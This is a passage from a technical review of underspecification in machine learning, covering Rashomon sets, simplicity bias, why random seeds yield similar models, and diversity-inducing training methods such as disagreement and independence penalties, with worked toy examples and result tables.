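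We can list all the good small decision trees, so we can see how many of them a standard procedure misses. Parikh reports that Xin and colleagues found over 1,000 trees within 1% of the best performance on the COMPAS data. CART, a common algorithm that builds trees one split at a time, rarely produces one in such a set.

Language models that write code have a related problem, although there "underspecified" describes the user's request rather than the training pipeline. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled up to 25 programs for each ambiguous request. On a large share of the tasks, the models' programs followed a single interpretation, so their agreement did not reveal the ambiguity.

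### Measuring underspecification

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a measure of how underspecified a task is. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all models of a given architecture. They look for the largest subset $\mathcal{H}'$ whose members all have a low loss on training and validation data, and in which any two members give different labels on almost every input from a new distribution. The degree of underspecification is

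$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

where vol is the volume in weight space. Taken literally, the definition doesn't work. It covers tasks with two labels, so if model A differs from B on almost every input and B differs from C, then A and C must agree almost everywhere. No more than two models can qualify, and two points have no volume.

In practice, Teney and colleagues replace opposite labels with a weaker condition, which is that the models respond to different changes in the input. A model's input gradient $\nabla_x f$ lists how much its output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For two models, they add the penalty

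$$\cos^2(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x))$$

to the training loss. If one model responds only to the pixels of a bird's wings and the other only to those of its beak, the penalty is zero. For very small random changes to the input, the mutual information between the two outputs is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\cos^2)$. This is also zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so the outputs then vary independently.

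With this penalty alone, models can satisfy the condition by each relying on a few isolated pixels. These differences mean little, because real photographs don't vary one pixel at a time. Teney and colleagues therefore estimate the directions in which natural images do vary and add a second penalty on the part of the gradient outside those directions. There can't be more independent models than there are directions of natural variation. The number of independent models that still reach a low loss could indicate how underspecified the task is, though they leave testing this idea to future work.

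They tested the method on images made of four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to identify the label. In each of four tests, only one tile still matched the label. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the best result among eight networks.

| Informative tile | Ordinary training | Both penalties | Training on that test's kind of data |
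|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 85.1% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 61.1% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 62.1% | 68.6% |

The eight ordinary networks started from different weights, but all ignored three of the four tiles. A researcher who varied only the seed would have concluded that the task has one solution.

On photographs of tissue samples from several hospitals, the effect of a new seed depended on how much of the network it could change. When other researchers trained a full network with ten seeds to recognise tumours, its accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze the features of one of these networks and retrained only a linear classifier, and its accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of 68.4% across seeds. With the independence penalty, some classifiers on the same features scored higher than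 this and others lower. The best of 12 averaged 74.6%, or 81.6% when Teney and colleagues also restricted the gradients to natural directions. The frozen features therefore allow higher accuracy, but a user couldn't count on reaching it without labels from the new hospitals, which Teney and colleagues used to pick the best classifiers.

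## If many solutions exist, why do cheap variations land close together?

When a task is underspecified, many solutions fit the data. Which one a training run reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to lead to some of these solutions rather than others. Every run can therefore end in the same small part of a wide range of good solutions. A model with two weights shows how this happens, and it is simple enough to calculate what each method of varying the network finds.

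### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In the training data, both inputs always equal $y$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is then $(w_1+w_2)\,y$, and the mean squared error is

$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2), so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. To find out which input a model relies on, we can test it on (1, −1), where its output is $w_1 - w_2$. The output is 1 if the model relies only on the first input, −1 if it relies only on the second and 0 if it weights them equally.

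With a new random seed, training starts from different weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope is $2(w_1+w_2-1)$ for both. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and their difference never changes. A run that starts at (0.10, −0.05) ends at (0.575, 0.425), with a difference of 0.15 before and after. The order of the examples doesn't matter, because every example moves both weights equally.

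If the starting weights are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A model that relies on one input alone is seven standard deviations from the mean, so even a billion seeds would almost certainly not produce one. The runs stay close together because the starting weights are small, not because of the data. With a standard deviation of 1, the differences would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and many runs would rely mainly on one input. If every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, there is no spread at all. For example, every run that starts from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1).

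Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated. Parikh mentions regression with two predictors whose correlation is about 0.99. If the target is their average, a model that uses only one of them has a loss of 0.005. In this case gradient descent does reduce the difference between the weights, but about 200 times more slowly than it corrects their sum.

Dropout here multiplies each input to the trained model (0.5, 0.5) by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance α. The sum of the effective weights then has variance α/2 around 1, so the mean loss rises from 0 to α/2. The difference between the effective weights, which is the output on (1, −1), also has variance α/2 but does not affect the loss. A mean loss increase of 0.01 therefore allows a spread (standard deviation) of only 0.1 in that output. A spread of 1 would raise the mean loss to 1, which is as bad as always answering 0.

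Checking each mask, as Hsu and colleagues do, helps in a model this small. At α = 2, about 8% of the masks have a loss of at most 0.01, and the differences among these have the full spread of 1. But a network has to meet many conditions at once. If there were ten independent conditions and 8% of masks met each one, fewer than one mask in ten billion would meet them all.

The last layer can use only what earlier layers pass to it. If it receives both inputs, changing its weights can produce every solution. But if an earlier layer passes on only the average of the two inputs, the last layer has a single weight $v$ and a loss of $(v-1)^2$, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows any $v$ from 0.9 to 1.1. All these models output 0 on the new input, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0.

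### Where deep networks depart from the example

Unlike the two inputs above, real features differ in how easy they are to learn. Suppose the first input is twice as large, so that $x_1 = 2y$ and $x_2 = y$. Either input alone still predicts $y$ perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes $w_1$ twice as fast as $w_2$ and ends at (0.4, 0.2), so the larger input contributes 80% of the output.

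Depth strengthens this preference. If each input passes through two weights in a row, the model is $u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$. The slope for $u_1$ is now proportional to $v_1$, and the slope for $v_1$ is proportional to $u_1$, so weights grow faster the larger they already are. When training takes very small steps, the larger input contributes 93% of the output if all four weights start at 0.1, and 99% if they start at 0.01. Once the larger input's contribution has removed the error, the smaller input's weights stop growing.

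When the inputs are equally large, depth instead makes the seed more important. Suppose both weights for the first input start at 0.05 and both weights for the second at 0.15. All four grow by the same factor, so the products $u_1v_1$ and $u_2v_2$ keep their ratio of 1 to 9, and the model ends with contributions of 10% and 90%. Another seed could give the reverse. But if the first input is twice as large, the same starting weights give it 73% of the output.

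This suggests that deep networks trained from different seeds should agree when one feature is clearly easier to learn than the others, and disagree when several are about equally easy. Real networks have many more layers and nonlinear units, so this prediction needs testing.

### Planted features of unequal difficulty

Researchers have tested this by training networks on data in which several features each predict the label. Most networks use the easiest feature, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built inputs from 50 numbers, each of which determines the label on its own. For one number, a single threshold separates the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a network needs four thresholds to separate them.

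Shuffling one set of features across the test examples shows whether a trained network used them. The score is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, each tested with one and two layers, shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to between 0.49 and 0.51, while shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.00. A wide network still did not use the complex features when there were 249 of them.

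The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Shuffling the digits reduced the scores of four standard image networks to between 0.50 and 0.53, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave nearly the same result. The vehicles were informative even though the networks ignored them, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. But a model that used only the vehicles would fall outside a tolerance of three percentage points. The synthetic data are stronger evidence, because networks trained only on their complex features reached 100%.

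In the experiments on synthetic data, changing the optimiser, the nonlinear function or the size of the starting weights had no effect, and neither did dropout during training. In the two-input example, by contrast, larger starting weights were enough to separate the runs. Shah and colleagues also started training from weights on the line between a random network and one that already relied on complex features. Training still ended with a network that used only the simple feature unless it started more than halfway towards the second network, in which case some reliance on the complex features survived.

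Simplicity bias can even keep training away from the best solutions. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, while the complex features predicted it perfectly. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes. The best networks still used only the simple feature and reached between 94.0% and 94.9% test accuracy. A Rashomon set built around one of these networks as its reference model would contain much better models that ordinary training never finds.

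### How often do runs choose the same feature?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained each network ten times from different starting weights. The training images showed simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all varied together, so any of the four cues identified the label. The test images combined the cues in new ways. If all red objects in training were squares and all blue ones were ellipses, a network's label for a blue square would show whether it relied on colour or shape.

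A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on any other cue. With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and 33.3% when another cue does. The fully connected network and the transformer came close to these scores on average. If one run in ten had relied on another cue, their average when colour determines the answer would have fallen to about 93%, so apparently every run, or nearly every run, relied on colour. ResNet-20 also used some information from the other cues. When colour was no longer informative, the networks relied on size.

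On photographs of faces, the preference was weaker. Networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age, and this order was the same for all three architectures. But none of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

When features are equally easy to learn, networks trained from different seeds do rely on different ones. Shah and colleagues tested this with inputs in which every number followed the five-band pattern, and networks with different starting weights relied on different numbers. With few training examples, each network was only about 75% accurate, but averaging the predictions of ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%. In a comparison dataset with one simple but noisy feature, individual networks were also about 75% accurate. They all used the noisy feature and made the same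 mistakes, so averaging up to ten of them did not improve accuracy.

These two experiments fit the rule from the two-layer example, and they may help explain the mixed evidence on random seeds. The hundred copies of BERT in McCoy and colleagues' study all failed on passive sentences, but differed widely when subject and object were swapped. Perhaps one shortcut was much easier to learn for passives, while several strategies were about equally easy to learn for the swapped sentences. This is a guess, because nobody measured how easy these strategies were to learn.

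Teney and colleagues describe a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that also predicts differences between networks trained from different seeds. It assumes that data contain several "views" of each class, which are sets of features that can identify it. Networks with different starting weights learn different views, which is why averaging their predictions improves accuracy. The theory and simplicity bias are compatible if natural images contain many features that are similarly hard to learn.

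The planted features may not closely resemble natural ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because "feature" lacks a general, rigorous definition. They define the term and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The planted features also agree in every training image, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that exceptions in 1% of images can make a difference.

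### Are simple solutions more common?

One explanation of simplicity bias is that simple functions take up more of weight space, so that a network is more likely to run into them. Scimeca and colleagues take this argument from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who consider networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability $p(f)$ that such a network computes the function $f$ has an approximate upper limit:

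$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit. Complicated functions must therefore be rare, but the formula doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly. As a substitute, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. ResNet-20 also relied on the cues in this order, with colour first. But the test measures simplicity by training networks, so it comes close to saying that networks rely on the cues that are easiest for them to learn. Shah and colleagues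 avoid this circularity by counting the thresholds a feature needs, though this works only for data they constructed.

Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks to rely on a chosen cue, disturbed their weights and then trained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had relied on shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour as the disturbance grew, whereas those that had relied on colour continued to do so even after large disturbances. The loss also rose less steeply around colour solutions. Most networks along a low-loss path between a colour solution and an orientation solution relied on colour.

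These results suggest that solutions based on easy cues cover a larger region. The experiment with disturbed weights can't show that this is why easy cues win, because networks could also favor them by learning them faster. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), several studies have found that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. In the two-layer example, learning speed alone is enough for the larger input to win, because the network uses it to remove the error before it can learn to rely as much on the smaller one.

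The explanations are hard to tell apart even in the original two-weight model. Suppose we draw pairs of weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 and keep only the rare pairs that sum to 1. The difference between the two weights in each pair then has a standard deviation of 0.14, the same as after gradient descent. We therefore can't tell from the finished models whether random selection or training produced them.

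### Do the data favour one representation?

A different explanation is that good networks become alike because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, even when one learns from images and another from text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They propose three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation and to find it. Simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks, steers training towards the simplest fit.

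The argument about tasks implies that there are fewer alternatives to find, whereas simplicity bias implies that alternatives exist but training misses them. Feng and colleagues' results support the second account, at least for their task, because their diversity penalty uncovered equally accurate alternatives. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and a classifier trained to name bird species performs only one.

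Their explanation for larger networks also depends on simplicity bias. A larger network can usually represent everything a smaller one can and more, so size alone would add solutions. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations from different seeds. This could mean that width reduces the number of good solutions, but it could equally mean that wide networks have more good solutions and training reaches a smaller share of them.

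Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which the data really do fix the representation. The network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. If it succeeds perfectly, the similarity between its representations of $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that both occur together. Events that each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05 have a PMI of log 5, or about 1.6. This number depends only on the world, so every seed would give the same pattern of similarities and a CKA of 1. The derivation assumes that each observation identifies exactly one event, which photographs and captions don't do. Training to predict labels also constrains the representation much less than this, which fits the differences that Mehrer and colleagues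 found within classes.

In their main experiment on images, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training method and data. For each photograph, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in one model's representation were also its nearest neighbours in another's. Models that did well on a wider range of tasks agreed more with each other. Agreement between language and vision models also rose with performance, but only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain. The models differed in far more than their seeds, so neither result measures how much the representation would change if one architecture were retrained with a different seed.

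### Objections from 2026

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide representations can look similar even when they are unrelated. For two independent sets of $d$ random features measured on $n$ inputs, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 100 features and 10,000 inputs, it is about 0.01, but with 1,000 features and 1,000 inputs, it is 0.5. Depth can also inflate similarity when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, because deeper networks offer more chances of a high score.

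To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs, so that the rows of the two tables no longer correspond, and recompute the score each time. They count only similarity above the level that shuffling produces. If the original analysis reported the best match over all layers, they also take the best match after each shuffle.

After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar measures had shown between images and text largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but no longer in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one overall geometry. They compared different kinds of data, not different seeds, so the result doesn't show how much of Kornblith and colleagues' width effect would remain after the correction. The correction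 could matter for that effect because a convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of outputs.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects Huh and colleagues' explanation that they converge to a probability distribution over events in the world. The paper argues that representations can't converge to such a distribution because it is not itself a representation.

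*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that also applies to random seeds. It argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If two things always occur together, a state that responds to both could represent either one, or simply "one or the other". For example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical outputs on every training input, so CKA computed on those outputs is exactly 1, yet they give opposite answers on (1, −1).

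## Which training objectives produce different solutions, and do those solutions help?

Feng and colleagues penalise similar concept predictions, which requires concept labels for the training images. Other methods also train a model to be accurate on the training data while differing from another model, but they don't need concept labels. Some make the models' outputs differ on unlabelled data, and others make their input gradients differ. Another method takes a single trained network and changes its prediction for one chosen input as much as possible while keeping the loss within a set tolerance.

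### A second network that has to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network as usual. They then train a second one, $h_2$, to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first, $h_1$, on unlabelled images from a different setting. The second network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(h_2) + \alpha\,\mathcal{A}(h_1, h_2)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two possible labels, the agreement $\mathcal{A}$ is the average over the unlabelled images of

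$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the first label. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability of getting two different labels if we draw one label from each network's predicted probabilities.

Take the earlier bird example, in which striped wings and a hooked beak both mark species A. Suppose the first network relies on the wings. The unlabelled photographs show only mixed birds, half of them with striped wings and a straight beak and half with plain wings and a hooked beak. If every network gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9, three candidates for the second network have these losses:

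| Second network | Training loss | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the wings, like the first | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Answers A if either feature points to A | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Relies on the beak | 0.11 | 0.20 |

All three fit the labelled photographs equally well, so any positive α favours the beak network. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two features, such as colour and shape, that predict the label equally well. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations.

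The value of α matters when the alternative network fits the training data less well. If some photographs hide the beak and the beak network's training loss is 0.50, it does better on the objective than a copy of the first network only when α exceeds about 0.26. A large α can therefore lead to a model outside the Rashomon set, so users have to check the loss after training. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from one millionth to 1, depending on network size and the unlabelled data.

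They also tried training both networks at once, but advise against it because it may leave neither network with the ordinary solution. The easy feature is sometimes the right one, so a user will want to keep a network that relies on it.

The next table gives test accuracy for the better of two networks, first with ordinary training and then with the penalty. In the first three datasets, an easy feature and a hard feature both match the label in the training images, but only the hard one does in the test images.

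| Task (hard feature) | Unlabelled images from the test setting | Unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (shape) | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing (clothing) | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle (vehicle) | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | not tested |
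| Household objects, new image style | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |

(The coloured digits have a different baseline in the last column because that test used only five of the ten digits.)

The gains are largest where the experimenters deliberately added a misleading feature, and almost zero for household objects. The tumour result is more encouraging, because the experimenters added no such feature and unlabelled images from a different hospital still helped. Ensembles whose members differ only in the seed gained little on tumours. Averaging two ordinary networks gave 80.9%, against 91.9% for averaging two networks trained to disagree. The better network of that second pair reached 93.1% on its own, so averaging lost some of the benefit.

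However, picking the better network requires labels. For the planted features, Pagliardini and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on labelled images in which the easy feature was random. The comparison with ordinary training is still fair, because choosing between two ordinary networks in the same way gains nothing when both rely on the easy feature. But a user with only the original training data could find the second network and might not know whether to trust it.

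### Independence between heads

Two models can disagree and still rely on the same features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier and its exact opposite, which disagree on every image. The paper therefore trains models to give statistically independent labels on the unlabelled images, by penalising the mutual information between those labels. Mutual information is zero when one model's label gives no information about the other's. An optional second penalty prevents a model from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

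Their models share every layer of one network except the last, where each has its own head. In one experiment, each extra head added just 34 weights. Each training step takes only about twice as long as an ordinary one.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of Waterbirds, from which they removed every training image of a bird in the wrong setting. They then chose between two heads using labels for the 16 images from the new setting on which the heads differed most. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, where guessing scores 50%.

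| Two models trained as | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Heads with the independence penalty, better head chosen with labels | 82.4% |

The middle row separates the effect of the labels from that of the objective. Labels for choosing a model hardly help if neither candidate uses the bird. With suitable candidates, very few labels are enough. Four labels gave better results than 128 did for two other methods, one of which was the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues. (Those methods didn't have the unlabelled images, which carry information of their own.)

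The experiment shows that the objective matters as well as the number of separate layers, since Gillis and colleagues' ordinary heads also shared all their features but ended up almost identical. It doesn't show that last-layer changes can find the alternative in any network, because the penalty also trains the shared layers and so can preserve features that ordinary training would have discarded.

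Lee and colleagues ran a small test that resembles the earlier model with two inputs that always agree. They used three inputs, each able to separate the two classes, and measured how strongly each model's output correlated with each input. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, whereas the penalised heads spread out towards solutions that relied on one. Lee and colleagues conclude that random seeds produce too little variety to cover the set of near-optimal functions.

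The benefits are smaller on more realistic data. In one chest X-ray dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, and a network can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, the method raised the score for ranking images (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) from 0.717 to 0.737.

The method can also do worse than simpler ones if the training data contain exceptions. On the original CelebA task, retraining with more weight on the examples that a first network got wrong reached 81.1% accuracy in the worst group, against 55.0% for the two heads. Those results relied on a validation set with group labels to tune the settings. When the settings were tuned on average accuracy instead, retraining reached 40.6% and the two heads 55.0%.

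### Which measure suits which unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure. Two models that always contradict each other have maximal mutual information, because either model's label can be predicted from the other's, so they are penalised as much as two identical models. In their test, minimising mutual information selected a classifier that mixed the two features, while maximising disagreement selected the one that used only the second.

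The bird example suggests that both measures can work, but on different unlabelled data. Let $r$ be the share of mixed birds among the unlabelled photographs, with each kind of mixed bird equally common and each kind of ordinary bird equally common. The wings-only and beak-only networks give different labels on exactly this share, and the mutual information between their labels, in bits, is

$$I = 1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

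At $r = 0.5$ it is zero, so the penalty favours the pair. If all the birds are mixed, it is 1, the same as for two identical networks. At $r = 0.05$ it is 0.71, so the penalty only weakly favours the beak network over a copy.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran their test on unlabelled points taken only from the regions where the two features conflict ($r = 1$). In Lee and colleagues' own small example, the unlabelled points covered all combinations of the features. The unlabelled Waterbirds images also suited Lee and colleagues' measure, because each kind of bird appeared equally often over water and land.

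Disagreement has the opposite problem when most of the unlabelled birds are ordinary ones, because the second network can disagree on those only by contradicting the first network's correct predictions. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may then force the second network to make errors, and they used their smallest α for the tumour images. With both groups' methods, the mix of unlabelled images therefore partly determines which alternative the search finds.

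### Different input gradients

Another approach needs no images from the new setting during training. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trains many small classifiers at once, often on a shared feature extractor. It penalises each pair of classifiers for having aligned gradients at the training points, which is an early version of the gradient penalty described above. Two classifiers that fit the same training points give nearly equal answers there. Near such a point, each answer changes by roughly the gradient times the distance, so classifiers with different gradients increasingly diverge as inputs move away from it.

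On the images with four informative tiles, 32 networks with different seeds again used only the handwritten digit. Training with dropout raised the best accuracy on the other three tiles only to between 53% and 55%. With the gradient penalty, each tile was used by some of the models. Averaged over the four tests, the best of 8 models scored 73.7% and the best of 96 scored 78.5%, compared with 62.7% for the best of the 32 seeds. The best possible result for this type of network was 83.9%.

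In one test, 64 classifiers had to identify which of six activities, such as climbing, a photograph showed. The surroundings in each test photograph had never appeared with that activity in training. All the classifiers used the same features from a ResNet-50 with frozen weights.

| 64 classifiers trained with | Average classifier | Ensemble | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
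| Penalty on large output scores | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

Here too, the objective found better solutions in features it couldn't change. But a standard penalty on large scores, which doesn't reward diversity, did almost as well. Much of the improvement over plain seeds may therefore come from constraining each classifier, and the benefit specific to diversity is at most about one percentage point.

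Another benchmark has objects in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each network is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four test styles, the penalty improved the ensemble only from 82.0% to 82.5%, while the best single model improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. The penalty produced both better and worse models than ordinary training, and averaging them cancelled most of the gain.

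Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its accuracy on the test images, which shows what a perfect choice could achieve but inflates the results of any method that produces more varied candidates. They partly addressed this by testing the models they had picked using paintings on photographs from another collection. The score for recognising horses and people (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing) was 79.7 with the gradient penalty and 74.6 without it.

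Others had less success with the gradient penalty. In Lee and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below the plain ensemble's. Pagliardini and colleagues found that it either lowered accuracy or barely increased the use of the harder feature. They suspect that there are many ways for networks to have perpendicular gradients while still encoding the same information. Both tests used only two models, far fewer than the method's developers recommend.

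Teney and colleagues added their second penalty in 2022 for a similar reason, since models with perpendicular gradients can still give the same answer to every natural photograph. They also predicted that methods which train two models would fail on the four-tile images, because there are four features to find. Lee and colleagues tested this by training their method with two heads and with four. Four heads averaged about 73.5%, close to the result for 8 or 16 classifiers with the gradient penalty, though the four heads reached only 53.4% on the vehicle tile. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, their heads did about as well as before, but collections of 8 and 16 classifiers with the gradient penalty learned only the digit.

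### Changing one prediction at a time

A lender may want to know whether an equally good model would have approved a particular applicant. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, answer this by adversarial weight perturbation. They start from a trained network and one input $x$, and for each label $k$ they look for

$$\max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} f_k(x)$$

which is the highest probability that any model in the Rashomon set gives to that label. Gradient steps change the weights to raise this probability and stop when the loss exceeds the tolerance. With two labels, this gives one model that favours approval as strongly as the search can manage and one that favours rejection.

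To measure the conflict, Hsu and Calmon define the Rashomon capacity of an input. It is 1 if all models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of labels if, for each label, some model predicts it with certainty. If three models put the chance of repayment at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, the capacity is only about 1.01, even though the predicted label changes. For two models that give 0.85 and 0.10, it is about 1.37. These figures suggest that the scale is hard to interpret, and Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the probabilities differ greatly.

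Adversarial weight perturbation found higher capacities than training 100 networks from different starting weights, on data about income, reoffending and school mathematics results and on CIFAR-10. This is expected, because the method searches for conflicting predictions. Many of the retrained models were also redundant. On the reoffending data, 10 well-chosen models reproduced almost all the variation among 163.

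This approach requires a separate search for every combination of input and label, as *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* points out. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten labels, so it would need 100,000 searches. Each search starts from a trained network, so it is much shorter than retraining.

The method also explains little about why the models conflict. A large network may be able to learn an exception for one applicant while treating everyone else as before. That would prove that models within the loss tolerance can give this applicant different labels, which is what the applicant might want to know, but it wouldn't show that the data support a second way of judging applicants in general.

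### When forced differences do harm

The objectives above mostly serve to find a better single model. As a way to improve an ensemble, forced diversity has a poorer record. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues found that it can harm ensembles of large networks. An identity for the squared error suggests one reason. If $M$ models predict $f_1, \ldots, f_M$, their average is $\bar f$ and the correct answer is $y$, then

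$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

The last term is the spread of the predictions. More spread lowers the ensemble's error only if the models' own errors rise by less than the spread does.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and two weak networks both predict 0.6. Pushing their predictions apart to 0.9 and 0.3 leaves the average at 0.6, so the ensemble is no worse. Two strong networks that both predict 0.98 can't be pushed that far apart without lowering the average, because a probability can't exceed 1. If their predictions differ by 0.6, one must be 0.4 or lower, and the average is at most 0.7. Large networks are often this confident on familiar data, so forcing them to differ there mostly makes one of them wrong.

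Training networks to disagree only on unfamiliar images avoids most of this loss of accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used unlabelled images from the other five. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for a plain ensemble. On photographs of objects from neither group, most of the top probabilities from the ensemble trained to disagree were below 0.7, while the plain ensemble and inference-time dropout often gave more than 0.9. A user who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs may accept losing 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

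But the networks can also disagree in ways that don't help. Suppose that in the bird example all the unlabelled photographs were taken at night. A second network could use the wings by day and reverse its answer at night. Its training loss would be 0.11 and its agreement 0.20, the same as for the beak network, so the objective favours neither. Training will probably find whichever is easier to learn, and darkness is easier to detect than the shape of a beak. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also observed that larger networks needed a weaker penalty, which they attribute to such shortcuts.

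Benoit and colleagues (2024) found that the results of such methods depend strongly on both the unlabelled data and the pretrained model. A user who sees two networks disagree therefore still has to find out what each one relies on. Lee and colleagues suggest using heat maps of the image regions that influence each head. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, the maps for a single training image showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. The experimenters could then choose between the heads without any new labels, but only because they already knew they wanted the one that used the vehicle.

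## What follows for explanations, agreement between models and model choice?

Most users have only one trained network, and they apply SHAP or a similar method to it to learn what a prediction depends on. Even if the resulting explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts how the output would change if the inputs changed, it describes only one member of the Rashomon set. An equally accurate member may need a different explanation.

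### Contradictory reasons for one decision

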